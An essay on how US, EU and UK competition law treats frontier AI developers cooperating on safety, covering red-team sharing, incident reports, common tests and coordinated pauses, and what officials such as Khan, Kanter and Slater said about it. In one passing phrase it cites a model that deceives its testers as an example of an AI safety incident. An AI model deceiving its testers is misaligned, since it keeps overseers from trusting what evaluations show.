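# What competition officials have said about safety as a reason for AI companies to cooperate

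## The law on cooperation between rivals, and what an official's remark can do

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts what rival companies may agree with one another. It covers monopolies and mergers as well, but agreements are the part that touches the companies building the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These frontier developers compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and some of them also want to cooperate on safety. They might swap test results or warn each other of accidents. At the far end they might make a slowdown agreement, meaning an agreement to delay, limit or pause the building or release of models. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government to say which kinds of safety coordination the existing law permits, as Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, recounts.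 (Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants the law to leave more room for such work, which is worth remembering when he concedes a point to the other side.)

Courts have the final say on what the law allows, but so far most answers about whether AI companies may cooperate on safety have come from officials, in speeches, op-eds, interviews and testimony. Many of them work for enforcers, the agencies that apply competition law: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the United States, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in the United Kingdom, and the European Commission in the European Union. Judging their statements requires some knowledge of the rules they were discussing and of how much weight an official's statement carries.

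### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw all contracts, since every contract restrains the people who sign it. Justice John Paul Stevens acknowledged this in the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), and wrote that Congress had left the courts to give the words a workable meaning. The courts have read them as banning only unreasonable restraints, and have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

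Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals are illegal whatever reason the parties give for them, and judges do not consider whether a fixed price was fair or a limit on output sensible. The FTC's guide for businesses lists price fixing, bid rigging and market division as agreements of this kind. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output under the same rule.

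Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court described three steps in *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), a dispute over what colleges may give their athletes. The plaintiff must first prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect. If the plaintiff does, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale. The plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit. A group of professors told the Court that since 1977 judges had disposed of 809 of 897 rule-of-reason cases because the plaintiff had not shown the anticompetitive effect. The choice of test therefore often decides the case, and a lawyer advising an AI company will worry about it before almost anything else.

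Both tests require an agreement, so a company that decides on its own to hold back a model falls outside Section 1. The FTC and the Antitrust Division can both bring civil cases, but only the Division can bring criminal ones. The U.S. Code's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* sets the maximum fine at $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who can also be imprisoned for up to ten years. State attorneys general, private businesses and individuals can also sue. Private plaintiffs file most American antitrust suits and can claim three times their losses.

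### Why safety is a weak defence

Discussions of AI safety and antitrust regularly return to the government's 1972 suit against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The Society, which had about 69,000 members, had a code of ethics that forbade competitive bidding. Engineers were not to quote a price until the client had chosen one of them for the job, and they were to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices first. The Society argued in its defense that bidding drives fees down, that low fees tempt engineers to do inferior work, and that inferior engineering endangers the public.

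The trial judge made no finding on whether competition had actually led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether he should have, and Stevens concluded that he did not need to. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only an agreement's effects on competition. A defendant may argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is harmful, an argument Stevens called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He added that an exception for dangerous goods would come close to repealing the statute, because so many products, including cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts, cause serious harm when they are badly made. An industry that thinks it needs different treatment should ask Congress, which has exempted farm cooperatives and parts of the insurance business, among others.

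If AI developers were in the Society's place, the court would not accept the defence that racing each other makes their models more dangerous, even if they could prove it.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI companies than the Court was with the engineers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. This is a good economic objection to Stevens's reasoning. He assumed that customers weigh safety along with price when they choose a supplier, but customers have little reason to weigh a danger that falls on strangers. The objection is weaker as law, because a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer, and that did not persuade the Court.

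A footnote in the opinion offers limited support for cooperation on safety. It says that courts have upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety if they have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or the seller. Its example, *Tripoli v. Wella*, concerned one manufacturer's limits on the resale of its own products, which differs from an agreement among four rivals. The condition that a restraint have no anticompetitive effect also removes most of the support the footnote might offer.

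The Supreme Court has not weakened this holding over time. In 1978 Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed with the result but would not join this part of the opinion, because they thought it reached too far. In 2021 a unanimous Court relied on it in *Alston*, where colleges argued that their rules served higher education. The Court answered that it had regularly refused to excuse restraints of trade on the ground that they serve important social aims.

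A developer defending joint safety work in court can still argue that it makes the product better or gives customers reason to trust it. A court can weigh that argument because it is about competing for customers. How much of a safety rationale can be restated in these terms depends on the agreement.

### The European and British versions

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses, decisions of trade associations and looser "concerted practices" if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. One of the treaty's examples is limiting or controlling "production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely describes a slowdown agreement. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, an enforcer need not prove its effects, so this category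 is a rough counterpart of the American per se rule.

Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lifts the EU's prohibition on anticompetitive agreements from any agreement that meets four conditions. In principle, even an agreement with an anticompetitive object can qualify. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction in the agreement must be indispensable, and it must not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The parties have to prove all four. The Commission has also exempted some classes of agreement in advance through regulations called block exemptions, which apply to agreements that keep to set limits. The 2023 block exemption for joint research is based on the view that such cooperation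 is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets.

In British law, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 repeats Article 101(1) for trade within the United Kingdom, and section 9 of the Act repeats the four conditions.

So officials in Brussels or London would consider a company's safety argument, which an American court probably would not, since safer technology can at least be presented as technical progress. The company must also meet the other conditions. It is hard to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit when the main beneficiary is the public at large, and harder still to show that the agreement doesn't eliminate competition if the parties are most of the leading firms in the field.

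### Four developers and four agreements

Suppose four frontier developers that together hold most of the market (a) share the results of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong); (b) share reports of safety incidents and near misses; (c) adopt a common test that each will run before releasing a model; and (d) agree to pause when a model fails it.

In the United States, courts would almost certainly judge the sharing of red-team results under the rule of reason, and would probably allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to this in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. The risk comes from other information shared along with the results. A rival with access to an unreleased model learns what is coming and roughly when, and a report that mentions launch dates or prices lets companies compete less hard without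 agreeing to. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies of their venture can limit any damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover jointly designed red-teaming. It does not cover exchanges of price or marketing information that the research does not need.

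The same test applies to incident reports, but the risk is lower because an account of what went wrong last month reveals little about next year's product. Sharing details such as a customer's name would raise the risk, as would meetings that drift into business plans. If the incident is a cybersecurity threat, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the exchange from antitrust law. The act was originally due to expire in September 2025, and the exemption lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The exemption also may not cover some AI incidents, since a model that deceives its testers is not obviously a cybersecurity threat. Felstead (2026) proposes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Congress write an express exemption for AI risks.

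The common test is a form of standard-setting, which again suggests that the rule of reason applies. If the test costs so much to run that only the four can afford it, and customers come to insist on it, a smaller rival has a plausible complaint that it has been shut out. The agreement is about measurement as long as each developer decides for itself what to do with a bad result. But if all four understand, even without writing it down, that a model which fails will not be released, they have already made agreement (d). The law specifically protects standards bodies that have open and balanced procedures, but four companies settling a test among themselves probably don't qualify.

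The pause carries the serious risk because it is an agreement among rivals about when to release products. Even Felstead, who is sympathetic, sees a considerable danger that a court would treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se. The four have one decent argument against that. In *Alston* the Supreme Court warned judges to keep the per se rule for cases where they have "considerable experience with the type of restraint at issue", and no judge has much experience with a pause triggered by a failed safety test. They might also cite *Board of Regents*, in which the Court spared football's television rules per se treatment because a league cannot exist without some agreement between its teams. That comparison is weak, because developers release models all the time without any pause, so the pause is not essential to having a product.

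Even if the four companies win that argument, they face the same problem as the engineers. Under the rule of reason they must show a benefit to competition, and keeping dangerous models off the market does not count as one. They could try to present safety as a competitive benefit by arguing that a credible pause makes customers trust the whole industry. But an agreement that stops all the leading suppliers at once leaves those customers without an alternative during the pause, and a court would be unlikely to consider that competition.

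How the parties design the pause changes the odds. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing in 2023, in four versions, and Felstead has graded each of them:

| Version | How it works | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers bind themselves to pause | Considerable, possibly illegal per se |
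| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, whose findings trigger pauses at all of them | In between; an independent auditor and objective tests help the case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and a penalty for defecting make a pause effective, but also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a private pause to work.

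The conclusions would be much the same in the EU and the UK, though the legal reasoning differs. The first three agreements should be defensible if the companies limit them to safety data and leave the test open to others. The pause looks like a restriction by object and would have to meet the four conditions for exemption. It would have the best chance of doing so with a narrow trigger and a short duration, which bear on whether the restriction is indispensable.

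### What an official's word is worth

If the head of a competition authority said in an interview that such a pause sounded sensible, the developers would gain less than they might think, as the American oil industry found out in the 1930s. In the spring of 1933, gasoline sold for less than it cost to make. That autumn, the Secretary of the Interior told an industry committee, "Our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis." He was in charge of the petroleum code under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute that let industries write their own rules with the President's approval. He later approved four programmes under which the major companies bought up surplus gasoline.

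From early 1935 the companies ran their own buying programmes. The government prosecuted, a jury convicted, and the Supreme Court let the convictions stand in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). The companies had not followed the procedure Congress had laid down for exemption, and the knowledge or tacit approval of government employees could not replace it. Even conduct that officials had properly approved became illegal once the Recovery Act expired. A Secretary's speech, followed by formal approval of similar schemes, did not protect the companies, although it was much stronger encouragement than any interview.

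An official's remark does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the last two can sue without a federal agency's consent. It hardly binds the official's own agency. Officials often say in speeches that the views are "my own", and at the FTC this reflects a real limit, because the commission acts by majority vote and a single commissioner cannot commit it. In testimony to Congress, the written statement may represent the whole commission's views, while the spoken answers represent only the witness's.

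Still, remarks are evidence of something. Investigations are slow and expensive, enforcers can open only a few, and what their leaders say in public is a fair guide to which ones they would like to open. The effect is lopsided. A warning has force at once, because it takes only one enforcer to start a case. Reassurance from the same person removes one possible plaintiff, for now, and leaves the others. (Whether AI companies really hold back for this reason is a separate question of fact.)

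Officials have firmer ways of committing themselves. In descending order of legal weight:

- A statute changes the law itself, and is the only one of these that can give an antitrust exemption, freeing specified conduct from competition law whoever sues.
- An individual letter gives an agency's present view of one planned agreement, and is worth most to the company that asked for it.
- Guidelines set out how an enforcer will analyse a whole class of agreements, sometimes with a safe harbour (published conditions under which it will not normally sue), but the enforcer can withdraw them, as the US agencies did in 2024 with their guidelines of 2000.
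- A speech, op-ed, interview or piece of testimony shows what an official thinks worth pursuing or leaving alone, and can change with the official.

In the United States, a company can ask the Antitrust Division how it would respond to conduct the company is planning. The Division answers in a business review letter, and the FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. The Division can reply that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead found nothing in the law to stop frontier developers from asking, but suspected in 2025 that they had not done so partly because the Division might decline to say, which would leave them more exposed than before.

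The details of a statement therefore matter more than its tone. Most of them concern who spoke, in what capacity, about which conduct, on what reasoning, and with what follow-up. A White House adviser or a former agency head may be well informed but cannot open or close a case. The conduct needs particular care because officials talk about AI competition in general far more often than about safety cooperation, and others then quote their general remarks as if they were about safety cooperation. An official who says that safety is no defence under Section 1 is restating the ruling in the engineers' case, but one who calls safety a pretext for reducing competition is making a claim about motives, which needs evidence. Many remarks have not been followed by a guideline, a letter or a lawsuit.

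## Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, 2023 to January 2025: no exemption for AI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Lina Khan chaired the FTC and Jonathan Kanter headed the Antitrust Division. Both were nominees of President Biden who thought that decades of weak enforcement had let a few companies, many of them in technology, grow too powerful. They feared the same would happen in AI. Over the next two years, Khan repeatedly said that AI gets no exemption from the law, and Kanter made much the same point.

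Neither official said this in response to companies that wanted to cooperate on safety, though it can sound like a refusal of such cooperation. Their main speeches and articles on AI covered cloud computing, chips, pricing software, fraud and writers' pay, but never rival developers working together on safety. The closest either came was an answer Kanter gave about news organisations.

### The op-ed of May 2023

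In *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, published in the New York Times on 3 May 2023, Khan wrote that AI tools may be novel, but "they are not exempt from existing rules". She compared the moment to the mid-2000s, when Facebook, Google and others offered services that looked free but ended up taking people's personal data in exchange. She thought better policy could have prevented this and wanted officials to do better with AI.

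Much of the article lists what could go wrong. A handful of companies control the cloud services, computing power and data that start-ups need, and could use that control to shut rivals out. AI can help scammers write more convincing messages. Models can pick up bias from their training data or expose private emails. Only one item concerns agreements between competitors, and it is about companies that use software to set their prices, not companies that build AI. The article warns that such software, used to price "everything from laundry detergent to bowling lane reservations", can help companies collude. If several sellers hand their pricing to the same program, prices can rise together without the sellers meeting.

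*Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023), a Fortune report, dropped the distinction within a day. It presented the point as one about "collusion between giants", which reads as if Khan had accused the big AI companies of conspiring with each other.

She ended by asking whether America could lead in technology without accepting "race-to-the-bottom business models" and monopolies. In AI safety, the phrase "race to the bottom" has another sense. Felstead uses it for developers who cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind, and he recommends that they coordinate. Khan meant business models that exploit users, and she recommended more competition. They may both be right, since they have different harms in mind. A customer who dislikes being spied on can switch to a rival if there is one, but a dangerous model can injure people who aren't customers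 and can't protect themselves by switching. Khan did not discuss harms of that kind in the article, so it is hard to know what she would have said about a case where competition itself was the problem.

### July 2023: two chances to comment

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to share information about managing AI risks (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Four of them went further on 26 July, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant to advance safety research and identify best practices (Anthropic, 2023).

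Several direct competitors had promised to exchange information, and four of them had founded the Forum. Antitrust agencies would normally take an interest in such arrangements. While in office, neither Khan nor Kanter appears to have commented publicly on the commitments, the Forum, or any joint safety work by AI developers. Khan gave many interviews, including one to the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that November, so she may well have mentioned the subject in passing. But a commentator looking for an official's view in 2024 had to use one about the news media. Khan did comment on the companies' request for an antitrust waiver in October 2026, long after she had left the FTC.

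The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law, and it can sue a company that breaks a public promise. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, predicted that the agency would probably find ways to enforce the White House commitments too. If that was right, the FTC could act against a company for failing to share risk information, even though it had never said whether competition law allowed the sharing. The White House's involvement did not settle whether it was allowed, as the oil companies' experience in the 1930s had shown.

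### Stanford, November 2023

Khan gave the formula its best-known wording on 2 November 2023, in a talk at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). In the prepared text, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2023), she starts with a joke by the investor Bill Gurley, who had recently said that Silicon Valley succeeded because it is so far from Washington. Gurley had been describing how powerful companies bent regulation in their favour at the expense of smaller ones.

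Khan answered that the federal government had done a good deal to make Silicon Valley possible. A 1956 settlement forced AT&T to license its existing patents without charge, and young companies built on them. IBM began selling software separately from hardware after the Justice Department sued it. The 1998 suit against Microsoft kept the company from shutting out newcomers, including Google.

Near the end, she turned to AI. She said the FTC was examining whether companies that control cloud infrastructure and GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on, could charge excessive prices or impose coercive terms. She then said that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", and that the agency would make sure "claims of innovation are not used as cover for lawbreaking".

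That last clause is about pretext, but the pretext Khan named was innovation, not safety. A dominant company claims innovation when it tells an enforcer that an exclusive contract or acquisition will bring better products sooner. A group of developers proposing to delay a model would be telling the enforcer nearly the opposite. Khan might well have been just as suspicious of them, but nothing she said in the talk implies that she would have been.

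Even the first half of the formula is broader than some quotations of it suggest. *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*, a write-up by the event's host, SIEPR, quotes her as saying that there is no exemption from the "[antitrust]" laws. The write-up added the bracketed word, and her prepared text has no such limit. She was also worried that evening about AI-enabled scams, and the laws on the books include those against fraud. She repeated both halves at the FTC's Tech Summit on AI in January 2024. In the excerpt *A few key principles*, they follow remarks on location data, web scraping and the training of models on other people's work, which have even less to do with agreements between rivals.

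### Washington, March and April 2024

On 13 March 2024 Khan spoke at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, about "national champions", meaning companies that a government shelters from competition at home so that they can win abroad. According to *FTC Chair Khan* (2024), an account of the event by the law firm Mintz, she argued that this makes a country weaker. She said that an economy that depends on one supplier is brittle, so a single shock can leave stores without baby formula, and that breakthroughs tend to come from outsiders. In her account, Japan and Europe protected their champions late in the last century and fell behind, while the United States sued IBM and AT&T and the personal computer followed. This history is somewhat simplified, since Japanese and European companies had other troubles besides protection. Her argument is relevant to any AI company that asks for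 leniency by citing a race with China, but it concerns dominant firms and has little bearing on joint work on safety.

The lack of an exemption for AI came up only when an audience member asked when the law should treat the same act differently because a person had used AI to commit it. Khan replied that price fixing and fraud are illegal, and that "using AI doesn't get you some type of free pass". She was talking about anyone who uses AI to break the law, whereas at Stanford she had been talking about the companies that supply AI and its inputs. The point is true of both groups, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide whether a particular safety project breaks the law.

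A month later, on 12 April, Khan made the remark that looks most relevant to cooperation. She told the American Bar Association's annual antitrust conference in Washington that "there's no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion", nor from those on price fixing, monopolization and fraud. She also said that technology companies had tried to "dazzle" policymakers. Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024) reports both her remarks and a lunch party across the street, where executives from Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were saying that AI could help to cure cancer and reduce poverty if regulators kept out of the way.

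Collusion is the right legal category for a slowdown agreement, which would fall under the same section of the Sherman Act as price-fixing. The sentence was a reply to companies that wanted light regulation so that they could move faster, though out of context it could be read as a warning to the Frontier Model Forum. The competition problem that enforcers were discussing that week was Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic. They worried that the giants were buying their way into the next market.

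### Kanter, May to December 2024

Kanter opened the Antitrust Division's workshop on AI at Stanford on 30 May 2024. His speech, which the Justice Department published as *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, mentions safety but does not discuss it as a reason for companies to cooperate. He noted "ongoing debates about how AI will impact safety and security", then said that antitrust law exists to preserve competitive markets and went on to discuss competition.

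Kanter had two main worries. The first was that AI needs huge amounts of data and computing power, which favours companies that are already dominant. The second was that if only a few AI companies buy or use the work of writers, artists and journalists, they can pay very little for it. Economists call this monopsony, the buyer's version of monopoly. His only sentence on agreements said that rivals who combine to set prices are acting together "whether or not an algorithm assists that collusion", with a footnote to a case about hotel rooms. SIEPR's *Promoting Competition in AI* (2024), which announced the workshop, nevertheless lists collaboration in machine learning and "AI standards and accountability systems" among the topics for discussion.

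At about this time the New York Times asked Kanter whether media outlets should be able to work together to suppress misinformation. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes his answer. He called it "a thorny issue", then said that "under the right circumstances" the law does not prohibit "efforts to improve safety", and that such efforts need not come at the expense of competition. This is the closest that either Khan or Kanter came to an official statement on safety cooperation. It concerns newspapers and broadcasters, and gives even them little legal guidance because it does not specify the right circumstances. It does show that Kanter did not regard every joint safety effort as collusion.

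Kanter and Khan then joined British and European officials in a general statement on AI competition, which the FTC announced in July 2024. Kanter gave his farewell address in Washington on 17 December. *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Farewell Address* is mostly about farmers, hiring and victories in court. He said that price fixing is the same offence "whether it is done by a human or a robot" and urged his successors to dispel the myth that less competition at home helps American companies abroad.

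Kanter backed his statements on price fixing with enforcement. He reported that a federal court in Washington State had just relied on a filing by his Division when it concluded that price fixing by algorithm can be illegal per se.

### Hope, fear and special treatment

Khan kept repeating this point because of what happened in the early 2000s. At Carnegie she recalled that officials then had thought digital markets moved too fast for any company to stay dominant, so government could safely stay out. Companies from that period became the giants she was suing. When their executives presented a new technology and again asked government for restraint, she concluded that an interested party's claims about how special its technology is are a poor reason to relax the law.

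In these speeches, Khan did not make the popular version of this argument, in which a company can win leniency by warning of catastrophe as well as by promising to cure cancer. The company can then ask for rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or for permission to stop the race while it is ahead. Khan said that companies "dazzle", a word that fits promises better than threats. The closest she came to the popular version was citing Gurley's stories about captured regulation, mainly to argue that government had done more good than he gave it credit for.

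Even so, much of Khan's reasoning applies. Outsiders find it hard to check a developer's claim that its model is dangerous or that it will transform medicine, and the developer may gain from being believed in either case. Enforcers are right to want evidence, but a developer's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. The incentives also differ, because the internet companies wanted freedom to do what was already profitable, whereas a developer that holds back a finished model loses sales. It may still benefit if all its main rivals stop too, since none can overtake it and they can all spend less on competing, so an agreement to slow down deserves all of Khan's suspicion. It is much harder to see what four companies would gain at the public's expense by sharing how they got a chatbot to explain a nerve agent.

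Khan's historical examples are AT&T, IBM and Microsoft, each a single dominant company that the government forced to make room for others. They are fair evidence for worrying about who controls cloud computing and chips. But none of them involved rivals who agreed on something for the sake of safety, so they can't show how often such agreements are shams.

Khan's statement that there is no exemption for AI also doesn't address the fact that most safety cooperation doesn't need one. Sharing red-teaming results or accident reports would probably be legal under the ordinary rules, and she could have said so without contradicting herself. Her statement does apply to an agreement to slow down AI development, and it is correct as a matter of law. A company that wants an exemption has to go to Congress.

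### The reply: say what is lawful

The Brookings commentary appeared on 8 July 2024. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, discloses that Microsoft and IBM are among its donors, and Microsoft was a founder of the Frontier Model Forum. The commentary calls the government's investigations of AI deals and partnerships warranted and accepts that a safety project could mask an anticompetitive alliance. It argues that the agencies should also make clear that collaboration on AI safety is "not only allowed, but also expected".

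Its model comes from cybersecurity. By 2014 some companies were reluctant to tell competitors about attacks on their networks, because lawyers had warned them that sharing information with rivals could raise antitrust concerns. The FTC and the Antitrust Division responded with a joint statement that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that information about threats is usually very technical and quite unlike prices or business plans, so exchanging it is highly unlikely to reduce competition. The statement explained how the two agencies would view this kind of sharing, but it was not binding and gave no one an exemption from antitrust law.

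This is a strong answer to Khan and Kanter, because it shows that an enforcer can refuse every exemption and still tell people what they may do. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, later published a similar proposal for the agencies to issue guidance confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

The cyber-threat precedent fits some kinds of AI cooperation better than others, though Brookings asserts in a single sentence that what holds for cyber threats also holds for AI. The comparison is fair for accident reports, which resemble reports of break-ins. It is less fair for tests on an unreleased model, which can reveal what a rival is about to sell. It fails for a slowdown agreement, because the companies would be discussing output. Brookings itself excludes that case by limiting its proposal to collaboration that does not affect "prices, output,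 or competitive intensity".

The Brookings proposal also calls for an enforceable code of safety standards, with penalties. This is a problem because output falls if a developer cannot release a model that fails the standard. Brookings points to similar bodies, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But that arrangement depends on an act of Congress. A joint statement by two antitrust agencies could clear the way for sharing information, but it could not create a regulator.

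The legal authorities Brookings cites are weaker than its proposal. It cites *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) for the idea that the rule of reason should govern collaboration designed to benefit the public. The passage it quotes is about the risk that criminal penalties will deter businesspeople from lawful conduct near the legal line. That supports the claim that uncertainty is harmful, but it does not make public benefit a defence, which the Supreme Court had refused to do that same year in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Brookings even offers the society's code of ethics as an example to follow, without mentioning that the Court had condemned the code's ban on competitive bidding.

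Khan and Kanter had some grounds for caution. Their agencies were investigating partnerships among the same companies, and defendants would have cited any reassurance in their briefs. But the 2014 statement was narrow enough to avoid that problem, and they could have copied its form. Anthropic had also asked the government for clarification while both were in office, so they could not say that nobody wanted it. In May 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, reported that technology companies and former enforcers still wanted guidance on AI collaborations. It quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, on the need for rules that separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

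Brookings had the stronger argument on the narrow question. The agencies could have written a page or two on test results and incident reports with little effort and without conceding anything about exemptions. Instead, in December 2024, with weeks left in the administration, they withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration that companies already had.

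## Gail Slater and the Republican FTC commissioners, 2025 to early 2026

Gail Slater, whom the Senate confirmed in March 2025 to run the Antitrust Division, was as hostile to special treatment for AI companies as Kanter had been. (She left after less than a year, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.) Her deputy Dina Kallay and two Republican FTC commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Mark Meador, held much the same view. AI companies had some reason to expect more leniency from President Trump's antitrust officials than from Khan and Kanter, because the new administration wanted American companies to win a technological race with China and often took their side against European regulators.

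In their main speeches, neither Slater nor the Republican FTC commissioners discussed rival AI developers who want to cooperate on safety. They said a good deal about exemptions and about companies that use a worthy cause as a pretext. In August 2025 the FTC also dealt with an agreement among truck makers that looks a lot like a slowdown agreement.

### The national-security plea

On 2 April 2025 Slater spoke at a Washington conference on "little tech", the start-ups that compete with the tech giants. PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025) reports her saying that companies in the AI race were asking for government support as "de facto, quasi national champions" and telling enforcers that they were too important to national security for antitrust law to apply to them for now. She called this "almost like an argument for a de facto exemption from the antitrust laws".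 MLex headlined its report *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms on national security grounds*. She was responding to claims about national security, not to a request about safety.

Slater (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation the American Way*, gave a fuller version at Georgetown University on 16 September. Put together, her argument runs like this:

1. AI companies say they are too important to national security for antitrust enforcement at this moment.
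2. The antitrust laws contain no such defence.
3. The plea has no natural limit. It depends on how important a company is, whatever the company did, so it would excuse everything.
4. The country does not have to choose between security and enforcement. It enforced the antitrust laws during the Second World War, and it broke up AT&T during the Cold War.
5. A protected monopolist makes the country weaker, because it can block other people's inventions. Competition produces the technology that wins races.

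Slater said that the plea becomes an exemption if one pushes it to its logical extension. She did not spell out the point about limits, but it is the most natural reading of her remark.

She was right about the law, since the decision in the engineers' case rules out national strength as a defence. The wartime history supports her argument less. In 1942 the Justice Department agreed to postpone antitrust cases that would interfere with war production, and Congress let the chairman of the War Production Board grant immunity for conduct the war required. The government did relax the law, but it did so openly and for particular conduct, which is very different from a company declaring itself exempt.

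AT&T is better evidence. The company claimed that the country would lose the Cold War if it were broken up. The Reagan administration broke it up anyway, and the country did not lose. Slater also credited the breakup with creating the wireless industry, which is too generous, since engineers at AT&T's own Bell Labs had worked out the idea of a cellular network in the 1940s. Her story about Thomas Carter is more convincing. Carter, a rancher, built a device that linked a two-way radio to his telephone, and AT&T fought for years to keep it off the network. Slater said that national champions are too often "national chokepoints". A company that owns something everyone else needs can decide which inventions reach the public.

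All of this is about a single dominant company. The Sherman Act covers monopolies and agreements between rivals in separate sections, and Slater's remarks at Georgetown were about what courts should do to a monopolist after it loses its case.

### Regulation and pretext at Fordham

Two days later, in *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Slater told a conference at Fordham University that antitrust enforcement is better suited to a young industry than regulation. She called regulation a sledgehammer and antitrust a scalpel. Regulators set rules for a whole industry in advance. Established companies often lobby for these rules because they can afford to comply when newcomers can't. Antitrust enforcers act afterwards, against particular offenders. If they act in time, she argued, broad regulation may prove unnecessary. She presented her argument as support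 for the AI Action Plan, the strategy the White House had published in July.

Her argument works for harms that come from market power, such as high prices or one company's political slant built into everybody's software. It doesn't work for a dangerous model from a company with many competitors, because an antitrust enforcer has no case against that company, before or after an accident, unless it has also harmed competition. Slater didn't claim otherwise, but this limit means that antitrust enforcement can't substitute for safety rules.

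Near the end, she said that privacy is an important consideration but that monopolists may use it as an excuse to hoard data and to stop rivals' products from connecting with their own. A footnote to the published text supports this by quoting Vice President Vance, for whom Slater had worked when he was a senator. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance had said that when "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", officials should ask who benefits.

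That footnote is the only place in these speeches where safety appears as a suspect reason. It is weak evidence, because Vance is not an enforcer and was talking about companies that ask for regulation, which they may lawfully do together. Still, the placement of the quotation suggests that Slater saw both privacy and safety as respectable reasons that a large company can exploit. She called for close scrutiny, which should give different results for privacy and safety claims. She described a pretext for refusing to share, whereas developers who exchange red-teaming results are sharing. Her worry would therefore apply mainly if they kept the results among themselves and excluded smaller rivals.

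### Kallay on immunities

Kallay (2025) made the most general case against exemptions. In *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry*, a speech given by video in November 2025 to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, she said antitrust immunities "should be limited and construed narrowly" and gave several practical reasons. She did not mention AI.

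Markets change while an immunity stays in place. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation gave Delta and Aeromexico immunity to coordinate prices and schedules between the United States and Mexico. The Mexican government later confiscated take-off and landing slots at Mexico City's airport and banned cargo-only flights there, which made it harder for other airlines to compete. The department ended the immunity in September 2025. Kallay also thought that existing exemptions encourage companies to seek their own instead of complying with the law. Companies also copy immunised conduct where no immunity exists. American Airlines and JetBlue modelled a domestic alliance on international ones, and the Antitrust Division had to go to court to undo it. Kallay cited a 2018 Division roundtable where participants broadly agreed that Congress should pass no more exemptions.

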